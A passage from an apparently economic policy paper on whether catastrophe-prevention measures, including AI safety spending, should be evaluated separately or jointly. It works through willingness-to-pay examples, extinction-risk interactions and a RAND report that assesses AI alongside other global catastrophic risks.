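| One | 50 percent | 40 percent | Like a 20 percent rise in consumption |
| Two | 67 percent | 64 percent | Like an 8 percent rise |
| Three | 75 percent | 78 percent | Like a 14 percent fall |

The best choice is to remove one disaster and leave the other two in place. Removing two is still better than removing none, so an official who only checked whether that package passed would spend too much. Removing all three is worse than removing none, even though each measure passed its own test.

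This is a strong objection to judging very large programmes separately, but the effect nearly disappears for small ones. If people would give up 0.5 percent of consumption to remove each disaster, and removing each one costs 0.4 percent, the second measure is still worth buying after the first, and so is the third. Most AI safety measures cost far less than 0.4 percent of a country's consumption, so officials can ignore the effect when they choose between, say, testing chatbots and backing up databases. The effect does matter for a programme that takes 8 or 16 percent of GDP, as some of the budgets based on Jones's model would.

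Separate tests are also still useful for ruling measures out. In the same simple model, if a measure costs more than people would pay for it alone, buying other measures never makes it worth buying. Officials can therefore test each large measure separately, taking the other threats as given, and then compare combinations of the few that pass.

Disasters that kill everyone can interact in the opposite way. Suppose humanity faces two unrelated dangers, each with a 50 percent chance of causing extinction, so its chance of surviving both is 25 percent. Removing one danger raises that chance to 50 percent, a gain of 25 percentage points. Removing the other then raises it to 100 percent, a gain of 50 points. So a measure that removes one danger is worth more once the other is gone, and one that isn't worth its cost alone could be worth it as part of a pair. If each danger had a 1 percent chance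 of causing extinction instead, the gains would be 0.99 and 1 percentage points, and judging the measures separately would make almost no difference.

Governments have some experience assessing such dangers together. A report by RAND (2024), written to inform the US emergency agency's response to a 2022 law on global catastrophic risks, assesses AI alongside asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. To calculate jointly how much to spend on all six, a government would need to estimate the cost and expected effect of the largest measures against each. It could leave out incidents too small to change how rich the country is, such as chatbot errors and deleted databases.
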